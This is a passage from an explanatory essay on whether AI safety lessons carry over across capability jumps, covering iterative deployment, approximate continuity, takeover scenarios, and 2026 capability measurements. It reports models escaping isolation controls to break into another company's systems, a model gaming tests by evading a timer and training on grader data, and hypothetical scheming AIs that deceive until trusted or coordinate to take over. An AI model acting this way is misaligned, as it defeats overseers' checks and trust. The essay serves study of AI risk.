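Marks replied in 2026 that he had understood the argument and still disagreed. He thinks there is some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe at each level of capability, and that work with weaker AI can change that chance substantially. Researchers can study how weaker systems fail, strengthen the world's defences, and get those systems to do useful safety research. How much this helps depends on how long people have with the weaker AI, how well they use the time, and how closely it resembles the AI that follows. A commenter whom Marks identifies as Ryan had already made the same point under the essay. The disagreement must be about how much knowledge transfers, and the essay isn't precise enough to settle that.

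Suppose that 20 problems could each be fatal on the first critical try, and that work on weaker AI solves each of them with probability *t*. If the problems are independent, the chance of having solved them all is *t*²⁰, which falls quickly as *t* drops below 1.

| Chance of solving each problem beforehand | Chance of solving all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 1% |
| 95% | about 36% |
| 99% | about 82% |

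Someone who believes the first row thinks people can learn a great deal from weaker AI but still expects them to fail, while someone who believes the last row expects them to succeed. The number 20 is invented, and real problems would not be independent, since one good method might solve several at once. That would improve the odds, as would a second safeguard that caught problems the first missed.

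Historical comparisons can't show which row is closest to the truth, because some support each side. A reply quoted in the discussion of *A non-review* points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, even if it has never run there. On the other side, a commenter on *Irretrievability* imagines physicists who fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing one with a tenth of the yield first would do little to reassure them, unless they could explain why a safe small explosion made a large one less likely to be catastrophic.

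Yudkowsky's examples are all failures, and *A non-review* objects that he and Soares describe reactor and spacecraft accidents but not the many reactors and spacecraft that worked. Even the Maginot Line example includes a success, since Germany also had only one chance to carry out its plan, and the plan worked.

Small satellites give a rough idea of how much a team can gain from other people's experience. According to a former aerospace engineer who commented on the essay, about half of the cubesats launched up to 2009 never made contact or went silent within days. Cubesats are cheap satellites made from standard parts, and many of the builders were students. The failure rate later fell to around 20%, which the engineer attributes partly to serious companies launching many copies of the same design and partly to beginners buying components that had already flown. No component of the first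 superintelligence will have already been tested in a superintelligence, though some parts of its design may have a long history in weaker systems.

The same engineer was surprised to find so little in the essay about handing safety research over to AI, which many people regard as the best hope. Yudkowsky had objected in his 2022 list that any AI weak enough to be safe without careful alignment would be too weak to do the work that could prevent others from building something deadly. If so, the AI that people need for the handover may already be dangerous. Ryan notes that several events could then count as the first critical try, including the handover as a whole, the first moment when the AIs could take over by conspiring together, and the arrival of the superintelligence they go on to build. If the AIs could already take over when they are given the research, Yudkowsky's first critical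 try comes at the handover, with the first transformative systems.

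## The case that experience builds up from one model to the next

Yudkowsky's argument depends on too little knowledge carrying over from AI that could not kill everyone to AI that could. Many people who build or study AI doubt that crossing this line matters so much, because they expect each new model to differ only somewhat from one already in use. The first transformative system would then closely resemble an earlier model whose use and failures were already documented, and its builders would have only a little left to learn.

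### How iterative deployment works

Iterative deployment puts this view into practice. After each release, the developer observes how people use the model and how it fails, fixes the problems it can, and uses the lessons to build a stronger model.

The developer has to release the model because users find problems that testers miss. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. An early version of the Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved bizarrely in long conversations. Its developers had evidently not expected anyone to exchange more than a few messages with it.

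Small steps let a developer encounter some surprises in weaker models, even though the total number of surprises stays the same. Suppose there are nine new kinds of failure between today's model and a much stronger one. A developer who gets there in three releases might meet three kinds each time, and could deal with the first six before building the strongest model. Going straight there would mean meeting all nine at once, in the model that can do the most harm. The benefit of small steps shrinks if the failures are unevenly spread, and Yudkowsky fears that the deadly ones all come at the end.

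### OpenAI's doctrine from 2023 to 2026

In its 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, OpenAI gave two main reasons for releasing models gradually. First, most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, so it was better to learn quickly from real use than to plan everything in advance. Second, a gradual transition would give people time to adapt and governments time to regulate while the stakes were fairly low. The company added that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, which suggests that a developer well behind the frontier will also learn less about safety.

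Two years later, OpenAI tied this policy to a theory of how AI develops in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company used to expect AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, when AI went from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. Developers can prepare for a sudden leap only by treating weak systems with more caution than they seem to need. But if AI develops continuously, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, so deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

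Elsewhere, however, the same document describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also says that some future models may be too risky for general release, in which case OpenAI might offer them only to trusted users, or release things the AI has made instead of the AI itself. That would be safer, but the company would learn less from it, so iterative deployment provides the least experience with the most dangerous models. For example, if an AI designs a medicine and only the medicine goes on sale, patients will learn about the medicine but not about how the AI behaves.

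In 2026 OpenAI began to ask for more evidence before release. In September, *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The company warned that this documentation would be hard to make as rigorous as aviation's, because each level of capability brings new complexity. In November, *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

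According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then suggested on the company's behalf that every developer should have to show adequate safeguards at each of a series of capability thresholds before going further. They did not say exactly where the first threshold should be. All this is compatible with a continuous series, since a model that improves steadily can still cross an important threshold. But the 2025 document treated release as the main way to learn, while the 2026 ones require much of the learning to happen before release.

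### The dispute over GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company held back the full version for fear of misuse. Critics said the fear was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI released a partial version and, months later, the whole model. In 2025, the company cited this episode as an example of the outsized caution people show when they expect AI to arrive in a sudden leap.

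Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who took part in the discussions about the release, objected to this account. He said that nobody had based the caution on a belief in sudden leaps (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each stage, so Brundage considered the episode an early case of iterative deployment. He worried that the new account shifted the burden of proof. If the company remembers a harmless precaution as a mistake, its staff may need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they can delay anything.

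Brundage has the better argument. Wearing a seat belt on a trip without a crash is not a mistake, and OpenAI could not have known in 2019 how harmless GPT-2 would be. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, makes a similar point in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. People were demanding that OpenAI publish the full model for anyone to download, and it could not have undone that release. Mowshowitz thinks the purpose of iterative deployment is to let a developer that expects nothing bad to happen test that guess while it can still switch the model off.

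Mowshowitz supports iterative deployment for current models, with proper precautions, but he expects "phase changes", when old precautions stop working or no longer match the threat. He thinks GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 may already have been examples. Another could come when AI no longer needs a person at any stage of an important job. If an AI can do only nine of a job's ten steps, it has to wait for a person to do the tenth, so it works at human speed. A model that can do all ten might score only a little higher on a test, but its owner could run thousands of copies day and night without anyone watching.

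Mowshowitz's other criticisms concern how developers use the method:

- He thinks iterative deployment is good only if developers use it partly to find out when to stop. He suspects that they follow it mainly for business reasons, which happen to agree with the safety case for now.
- A release does more than teach the developer about safety. ChatGPT set off a rush of money and attention into AI, so a company that releases models in order to learn may also shorten the time it has to learn in.
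- OpenAI relies on several layers of protection, but a model capable enough to get past one may get past the rest. Four independent safeguards that each miss one failure in ten would together miss one in 10,000. If whatever defeats one defeats them all, they would miss one in ten.

Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI worked this way, since some of its systems might differ greatly from earlier ones. Whether experience builds up therefore depends partly on developers' choices. A company could release smaller upgrades more often, but it would lose some of the advantage of surprising its competitors.

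### Approximate continuity

Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls the underlying assumption "approximate continuity". Under this assumption, general AI capabilities improve fairly smoothly and predictably as developers put in more computing power, research effort and data, with no large jumps relative to those inputs.

They make no such assumption about calendar time. Suppose that every tenfold increase in research effort makes AI one level more capable. Human researchers might need five years to increase their effort tenfold, but a company that automates its research might do it in two months. Capability would still be on the same curve, so by this definition it would not have jumped, but a human safety team that expected five years to prepare would have only two months. Shah and colleagues answer that AI would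 also have to do much of the safety work, which would then speed up too. The continuity argument therefore needs the trusted AI workers of the handover argument, at least once research speeds up.

If the assumption holds, developers don't need a safety plan that works for arbitrarily capable AI. They can plan for the next few increases in scale, test the plan as they go, and find the mistakes that appear only in stronger models. They can also prepare for some dangers in advance, just as parents who track a toddler's gradual growth can fit a higher latch before she can reach the door handle. DeepMind, for example, hopes to strengthen its containment before a model becomes able to copy itself out of the company's computers.

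Shah and colleagues accept that a single leap from the chatbots of 2025 to AI that makes all human work obsolete would very probably bring some major problem that nobody had foreseen. They can tolerate smaller surprises under three conditions:

- **Size.** A model should not go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step. The dangers that worry them most involve complex plans, which an unreliable model would probably bungle.
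- **Frequency.** Surprises should be rare enough that developers can afford an emergency effort for each one.
- **Breadth.** A sudden improvement should affect one narrow ability, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can do.

Their evidence comes mostly from earlier language models. Scores on broad collections of tests have been fairly predictable from the amount of computing power used in training. Scores on single tasks are less predictable, but the researchers found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to more than 90% correct in one step. GPT-3 did it on a set of mathematical word problems, and GPT-4 on a task chosen to trip up language models. Both steps were unusually large, with computing power increasing roughly tenfold or more.

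Some apparent jumps in capability come from the way people score tests. Suppose a question has a ten-digit answer and a model gets each digit right 80% of the time. It will get the whole answer right about 11% of the time, because 0.8¹⁰ is about 0.11. At 95% accuracy per digit, that rises to about 60%, and at 99% to about 90%. A score that counts only perfect answers therefore leaps even though accuracy on each digit improves steadily. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this is only partly reassuring. In practice people usually care about whole answers, and they may think of counting digits only after the leap has surprised them.

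Several things could make the assumption wrong. A fundamentally new way of building AI might improve at a very different rate, and DeepMind would then have to rethink its whole approach. Reasoning might become coherent enough to give models many new abilities at once, though Shah and colleagues think such a large jump is unlikely. Someone outside the company might discover a new technique that makes a model already on sale more capable. Users everywhere would suddenly have abilities that nobody had tested for safety, even though the developer had not changed the model.

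Failures may appear suddenly even if capability grows smoothly. The toddler's parents are safe because they know about the door handle and how high it is. An AI might reach the point where it can tell a test from real use, or where it could profit from deceiving its developers, without anyone having identified that point in advance. DeepMind's plan also does not cover the system Yudkowsky has in mind. It covers AI up to about the level of the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence for later work.

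### Slow adoption as time to learn

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there would be time to learn even if AI methods improved in jumps. A new method has little effect until someone turns it into a product and organisations change how they work to use it. Factory owners got little benefit from electric power for almost forty years after Edison's first central generating station, because they had to redesign their factories around electricity.

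They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. They had earlier listed about fifty uses of statistics and machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and most still relied on simple techniques that were decades old. Such caution is reasonable. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in tests it was partly predicting what a doctor already knew.

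Self-driving cars show the same limit on speed. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also learned from experience, but they took more than two decades because each round of driving on real roads could be only somewhat larger than the last without putting too many people at risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor use this to answer fears about misaligned AI. They argue that a system will have to prove itself on less important decisions long before anyone trusts it with important ones. If someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible and it steals them, its owner will shut it down and its makers will redesign it. They regard deliberate deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings and use other AI to catch it lying.

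Increasing trust gradually works well against a robot that steals paperclips, but Yudkowsky's patient thief would also earn more trust over time. Slow adoption gives investigators more time to find him, which is valuable, but it does not make him reveal himself.

The argument also assumes that most of the risk comes from using AI in the wider world rather than from developing it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an exception in which the company's models, during internal tests, got past controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. The break-in didn't require any hospital or bank to adopt AI. AI companies are also among the quickest to adopt their own products. Slow adoption may therefore protect hospitals but not the laboratories that build stronger AI, where the first critical try would probably take place.

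In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) partly meets this objection by limiting the claim. He says the framework is right "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates the research that improves AI. He takes that possibility seriously, but does not think any single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

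Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) gave the latest statement of the position in November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a research organisation called STABL. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but still think people and institutions will limit how fast society changes. They want resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand shocks, to become central to AI safety, because alignment is only one defence among many. They also plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. In their first trial, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents had written, and Kapoor and colleagues intend to repeat the trial regularly with newer models.

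### Studying a finished system before release

A developer can also gain experience between finishing a system and releasing it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that safety research would go fastest in this period. Until AGI exists, researchers have to work with weaker systems and guess which methods will still apply. Once they have it, they can run it under restrictions, look for ways it fails while slowly increasing its abilities, and use it to help with the research. Bostrom calls the sudden gain a "safety windfall", which runs out as people solve the easier problems.

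| Period | Assumed length | Pace of safety progress |
|---|---|---|
| Before AGI is ready to use | Varies | Moderate |
| Just after it is ready | Weeks to months | Very fast |
| Next | About a year | Fast |
| Next | Several years | Moderate |
| After that | Indefinite | Very slow |

In many of the cases that Bostrom models, the best plan is to wait a few months or years after AGI is ready before releasing it. In some, it is worth reaching AGI sooner so that the productive period starts earlier. These results depend on the assumed rates in the table and on counting only the interests of people alive today, for whom delay means more deaths from disease and old age. When Bostrom introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an online forum, he warned that other important factors would affect the best timing overall. The windfall itself does not depend on whose interests are counted, and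 it is plausible for any system that people can study safely.

Bostrom also considers what researchers could learn from testing the finished system. In one model, they start out considering it equally likely that the chance of catastrophe is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. The system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. Passing one test would lower the average to about 20%, and passing a second would lower it to about 12%, even if nobody made the system safer in between. But these figures assume that dangerous systems usually fail tests, and one that held off causing harm until testing was over would pass every time.

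*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) sees advantages in pausing later, because stronger models make safety research more productive and knowledge gained late has less time to go out of date before the final system. But waiting too long leaves the earlier models with less protection, and the pause itself may become too dangerous. If a fifth of what people know about keeping AI safe stops applying with each new model, only about a third of the original knowledge is still useful after five models. Experience can still build up, but only if developers gain new knowledge faster than the old knowledge expires.

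### What the view needs

Experience builds up this way only if failures appear early, while models are still fairly weak or few people are using them. Wide release helps reveal rare failures. If a chatbot does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a team that tests a thousand will probably miss it, but the public may see it on the first day. Release helps much less with failures that require an ability the model doesn't have yet.

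Learning from failures also requires that people survive them. In the "flash crash" of 2010, share prices plunged suddenly, and automated trading is thought to have contributed. Regulators were able to respond with new limits, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices fall too fast, because the stock market had survived. Useful lessons from earlier releases would not make up for an irretrievable failure caused by the next one.

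A failure adds to experience only if somebody notices it and traces it to the AI. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media. When a self-driving car crashes, investigators can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and the company's reputation suffers at once. But after years of debate, researchers still disagree about whether the programs that choose what people see on social media harm users. Some failures of advanced AI would be as obvious as a crash. For instance, OpenAI's staff caught the new failures of its long-running model during limited internal use. But if an AI gave thousands of officials slightly bad advice, the harm might be as hard to trace as any harm from social media.

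Finally, the fixes have to last. A fix that works only for the current model leaves the next one to fail in the same way, and a company under pressure from competitors may drop a fix that slows its product down. Developers also need enough time between releases. If a lasting fix takes six months and a company releases a stronger model every three, each new model will go out before anyone has fixed the failures of the one before it.

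## Whether every capability jump is a new first time

A developer that releases a stronger model every few months repeatedly runs systems that nobody has run before. Most of these first runs are harmless. Whether one is a first critical try depends on both how new the system is and what would happen if it failed, which people often treat as the same question.

### Novelty and lethality

A reader of Yudkowsky's essay on irretrievable failure suggested measuring an attempt's novelty and lethality separately. Novelty is how much the attempt differs from all earlier attempts combined, and lethality is whether its failure would prevent any further attempts. The reader reserved "one-shot problem" for an attempt that is both very new and likely to kill everyone.

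The Mars Observer was new but not lethal in this sense, because NASA lost the probe and went on to send others. A skydiver's five-hundredth jump is the opposite, because she has jumped 499 times before but will never jump again if both parachutes fail.

Every try in a series can also be new and lethal. In the reader's example, astronomers spot an asteroid ten years before it would hit Earth, and people deflect it with nuclear weapons. Then they spot a similar one only six months ahead, so they have to do the same job far faster. The third is too big for all the world's nuclear weapons to deflect, so they need a different method. Deflecting the first asteroid helps a lot with the second but not much with the third.

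Carlsmith points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that preventing a failure from ever happening means avoiding it on every try, not only the first. The total risk depends on how the chance of failure changes from one try to the next. Suppose the first try where failure would be lethal has a 10% chance of failing, and the tries are independent.

| Chance of failure on each try | Total risk after 10 tries | Total risk after 100 tries |
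|---|---|---|
| Stays at 10% | 65% | Almost 100% |
| 10% divided by the number of the try (10%, 5%, 3.3%...) | 26% | 41% |
| Halves each time (10%, 5%, 2.5%...) | 19% | 19% |

In the middle row, each try is safer than the last, but the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit, so failure eventually becomes certain if the tries never stop. In the bottom row, the first try accounts for more than half of the total risk across all tries. People who expect trusted AI to take over safety research are in effect assuming that risk will fall roughly as it does in the bottom row.

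Real tries may not be independent, because the risk might depend on a single unknown fact. Carlsmith's example is scheming, which ordinary training might not produce. If people thought there was a 10% chance that training produced schemers, and that a schemer would strike at the first opportunity, the total risk from scheming would be 10% however many tries there were. Surviving the first try would then be strong evidence that scheming wouldn't cause a disaster in later ones.

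The first AI's good behaviour would be weaker evidence about later systems if it had only a poor chance of taking over. Carlsmith notes that the ability to take over comes in degrees, so there may be no single moment when an AI acquires it, and each successive system may simply have better odds. An AI that put its chances at 20% might hold back, and people could infer little from its restraint about what a successor with a 90% chance would do.

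### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith distinguishes four situations in which AI could disempower humanity if it tried. Each has its own first critical try, and some are easier to avoid than others.

| Who could disempower humanity | Could people avoid ever reaching this point? |
|---|---|
| One AI agent, acting alone | Plausibly, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single agent |
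| Several agents that are able to coordinate | Harder, but people could delay or prevent it by relying less on AI to restrain AI and by stopping agents from coordinating |
| Several agents that seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting off communication between them is not enough |
| Several agents that seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than over a short period, because people have time to notice and correct each attempt |

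By Carlsmith's definition, a lone agent could consist of a hundred thousand copies of a model. He counts copies as one agent if they work towards the same goals in the world, and includes any successors they train to share those goals. He thinks people should try to ensure that no such agent is ever in a position to take over, by spreading power widely and continually improving defences. This would be difficult if an agent could copy or improve itself very quickly.

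Precautions against a single AI agent can create a group of agents that coordinate. If only a superhuman AI guard can stop a superhuman AI hacker, people will use the guard, and the guard and the hacker together may be stronger than everyone else. Carlsmith thinks people will probably end up depending on AI agents in this way if development continues unabated. People could give some of the guarding to AI that has no goals of its own, to tools whose workings they can verify, or to other humans. The agents may also have no private channel for planning together, though Carlsmith doubts that people could keep highly superintelligent agents from coordinating.

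Agents that never communicate could still act at the same time because they respond to the same event, such as a war that might improve every agent's odds. One agent's open bid for power might also prompt the others to act, either to share in its success or because they expect their own position to worsen if people catch it. The gap between attempts matters a great deal. If an AI escapes from a laboratory in one country and another escapes elsewhere six months later, people may have dealt with the first before the second gets going, but they probably won't have if the gap is three days.

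A group of agents may be able to take over by coordinating long before one agent could do it alone. The group's ability cannot come later than the single agent's, because a single agent is a group of one. Humanity could therefore face several "first" critical tries on different dates, and a developer who prevents one has not necessarily prevented the others.

Two commenters on Carlsmith's essay question the classification. One expects people to lose control before any AI is in a position to take it, by starting a process they can't or won't stop. That would be a critical try with no decisive strategic advantage. The other points out that someone fifty years ago might have thought it very dangerous for everyone to carry an AI assistant and depend on it for directions, yet nobody worries that Siri will suddenly send us all the wrong way. This is a fair warning against predicting in detail how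 future AI will behave, but it doesn't refute Carlsmith, whose four kinds concern what AIs could do if they tried.

### Crossing the line without noticing

More critical tries may follow the first, and Carlsmith warns that people won't necessarily know when one is under way. Developers currently rely heavily on evidence that a model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Relying on that claim is itself a critical try. If the tests underestimate the model's capabilities, its developer could build a model capable of causing a catastrophe while believing it was still well short of that.

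Measuring a model is hardest when it is new and unusually capable. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), it had reached the top of many of the objectively scored tests, so the company relied more on trends and staff opinions. In a survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three more months of work on the software around it.

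Late in its testing, Anthropic also found mistakes that could have led it to underestimate the model. It judged the risk of catastrophe to be low, and nothing in the document suggests that the model was close to being able to take over. But a developer whose tests can no longer measure the limits of a model's abilities can't say precisely how far the model is from being able to do so.

### What the 2026 measurements show

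The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year. Thirteen models set records between then and June 2026, or one every 53 days, and the average increase was about two points, which suggests that most releases are small steps.

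In September 2024, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that these models brought a one-off jump in capability and then progress two to three times as fast as before on three of four measures. Those three lean heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. The rate of progress did not change on the fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools.

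Another large step came in November 2026. Using data up to 1 September, Epoch AI had projected a record score of about 168 for 12 November, with a 90% range of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record-setting model. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November, and two days later Epoch AI gave Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in its newsletter, against a previous best of 169. That score was about five months ahead of the projected trend and at the top of the range.

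One such result could be luck, and the index is too imprecise to settle the matter. The score for Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model in June, has a 90% range more than six points wide, equivalent to over five months of progress.

Individual abilities have improved much more abruptly. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, in March 2026, people could solve all of them and the leading models scored below 1%. By November, Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, a result that ARC Prize verified. Only the setup differed between Astra's two scores, so an ability can improve sharply even when no developer releases a new model.

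Hacking ability matters more for safety than puzzle-solving does. Epoch AI's review *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Defenders planning around the trend would have expected that level of skill in November, but the model had it in April. Progress on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index also sped up, to between 1.86 and 4.3 times its earlier rate, depending on where the company placed the start of the faster trend. Anthropic had few tests hard enough to measure the model precisely.

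The size of a jump also depends on whether it is measured for one company or for the whole industry. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May and Fable 5 on 9 June, and the score of its best generally available model rose by almost five points in those twelve days. The industry record rose by less than one point, because OpenAI already had a model nearly as strong as Fable 5. However, a competitor's experience helps a company little if it cannot read the competitor's records of what went wrong. Anthropic's staff did have several months of experience with Mythos Preview by then, but most of its customers did not.

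The measurements of general ability fit DeepMind's assumption of approximate continuity fairly well. Exploiting software flaws is a narrow enough skill to meet one of DeepMind's conditions for a tolerable surprise, but an AI would also need it to escape from a company's computers.

### Smooth scores and new kinds of failure

A capability regime depends on how systems fail, and you can learn almost nothing about that from a score. Suppose an old model fails 100 programming tasks out of 1,000, always by giving up. Its successor gives up on 50, and on one other task it cheats by tampering with the program that checks its work. If nobody notices, the tampering counts as a success and contributes to the rise in the score from 90% to 95%.

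Mythos Preview cheated on two tests in ways that Anthropic had never seen on those tests. In one, the model had to make a training program run faster. It found a function that the timer didn't cover and moved the work there, leaving almost nothing in the timed part. In the other, it had to forecast a series of numbers. It found the data that the grader would use and trained its forecasting program on them. Anthropic excluded the runs from its results.

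The company nevertheless called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model yet by essentially every measure it had. It also rated the overall risk from misalignment as very low, but higher than for earlier models. Both can be true, because a model that misbehaves less often can still do more damage when it does.

Other safety results don't follow capability closely either. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which followed in June, was about as resistant as Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview to attacks that try to hijack a model while it works, and that some of its responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm had got worse.

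Conversely, scores can rise a long way before people change how they use a model. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index. A later model might need only a few more points to meet that standard, and managers might then stop checking its work.

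Developers could look for jumps more directly by comparing models' failures instead of their scores. If 2 of a new model's 100 most serious failures have no counterpart in the previous model's catalogue, the new model probably belongs to the same regime. If 60 have none, the developer is running an unfamiliar system, regardless of its score on the index.

### How long each model runs before the next

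Even small steps leave little time to learn if they come too quickly. Anthropic's release dates show how long its strongest generally available model stayed the strongest in 2026. The first four dates come from Epoch AI's list, and the 1 September date comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

| Model | Released | Time until a stronger model replaced it |
|---|---|---|
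| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 70 days (2.3 months) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 42 days (1.4 months) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 12 days (0.4 months) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 84 days (2.8 months) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 69 days (2.3 months) |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | Still the strongest in early December |

The average is 55 days. Claude Opus 5 came out in July but scored slightly below Fable 5, so it doesn't count as a replacement. Fable 5 was available for less time than the table shows, because Anthropic had to interrupt access soon after launch.

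The interval was shorter at least once inside Anthropic, whose staff began using an early Mythos Preview on 24 February, 19 days after Opus 4.6 went on sale. But the company then gained 105 days of experience with that class of model, at first internally and later with selected partners too, before it offered Fable 5 to the public.

Wide use exposes rare failures quickly, but having more customers doesn't speed up a failure that takes a year to develop. If a model wrote accounting software with a mistake that mattered only at the end of the tax year, Anthropic would, at the present pace, have replaced that model six times before anyone found out.

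The old model's record keeps growing after its successor arrives. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5* lists that model as still active, with no retirement before June 2027. People will keep learning from it for at least a year after its launch, though by then its developer will be making decisions about much stronger models.

Faster AI research would shorten the interval between releases. If progress doubled in speed and each release brought the same improvement as now, Anthropic would replace its leading model every 28 days. At ten times the speed, it would do so every five or six days. It could instead keep to 55 days and make each step larger, but that wouldn't give it any more experience for a given gain in ability. At 14 index points a year, developers have about 26 days for each point, and at ten times the speed they would have less than three.

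As the interval shrinks, safety work that takes a fixed amount of time would use up more of it. Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview widely, it spent 24 hours reviewing the model's alignment. That review would take up about 2% of a 55-day interval but 18% of a 5.5-day one. The company would have a growing incentive to shorten the review or skip it.

In April that prospect still looked distant. Anthropic's technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as without AI. The company estimated that its overall progress was less than twice as fast, because researchers also need scarce computing power to test their ideas at scale. It thought doubling the overall pace this way would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. If progress depends on productivity in the same way throughout, these figures imply that overall progress in April was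 about 1.3 times as fast as without AI. Anthropic has released three stronger generations of models since then.

### The climb to Armageddon

If each model runs for only a few weeks, a developer may settle for suppressing the failures it sees and moving on. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that succeeding at this suppression could be worse than failing. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first. A kind onlooker should refuse, so that she breaks a few bones instead of dying.

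Their argument about AI has four premises.

1. A safety failure will happen. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse they expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that AI is likely to have reached when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

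The philosophers present the conclusion that people shouldn't make AI safer as a puzzle, because it is surprising but follows from premises that are hard to give up. They don't extend it to sterilising surgical instruments or locking doors, because a lock doesn't help burglars become more dangerous.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that people will get good enough at safety to avoid the fall. Safety always depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can be. Improving safety also becomes disproportionately harder as it nears perfection, like hitting a shrinking bullseye, while causing damage takes no precision. Finally, even if safety keeps pace with danger on average, it will sometimes fall behind for a while, and later lapses will do more harm than earlier ones.

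These reasons support the first premise only if the series of jumps is long. Suppose human error keeps the risk of failure on each try from ever falling below 1%. At 1%, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% after ten tries, 63% after a hundred and over 99% after five hundred. Anyone who expects an endless series of dangerous jumps should therefore take the first premise seriously, but people who expect only a few, or think we could decide to stop, have no reason to treat failure as certain.

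An example shows how much depends on that premise. Suppose AI passes through three capability levels, where a failure would do 1, 10 or 100 units of damage, and count only the first failure. Without safety work, the chance of failure is 50% at each of the first two levels and 100% at the third, so the expected damage is 28 units. If safety work cuts the risk to 10% at the first two levels but does nothing at the third, the expected damage rises to 82, as the philosophers warn. If it also cuts the risk at the third level to 10%, the expected damage falls to about 9. Safety work lowers the expected damage as long as it brings the risk at the third level below one third.

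Safety work that helps only with weak systems can therefore do harm by encouraging people to build strong ones, while work whose lessons also apply to strong systems can do a great deal of good. The philosophers accept something similar about handles fixed to the rock face, which make a fall less likely and give a falling climber something to grab.

Counting only the first failure also hides a difference between climbers and AI developers. Cappelen and colleagues answer the objection that people learn from failures by saying that their reasoning applies again to every new climb. But a climber who falls starts again from the ground, while AI developers keep their methods, their computers and usually the model itself, so they can continue from almost the capability level they had reached. Without safety measures, they might have an early disaster and then a later one. Letting AI fail early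 would help only if the failure persuaded people to stop or taught them how to avoid the next one.

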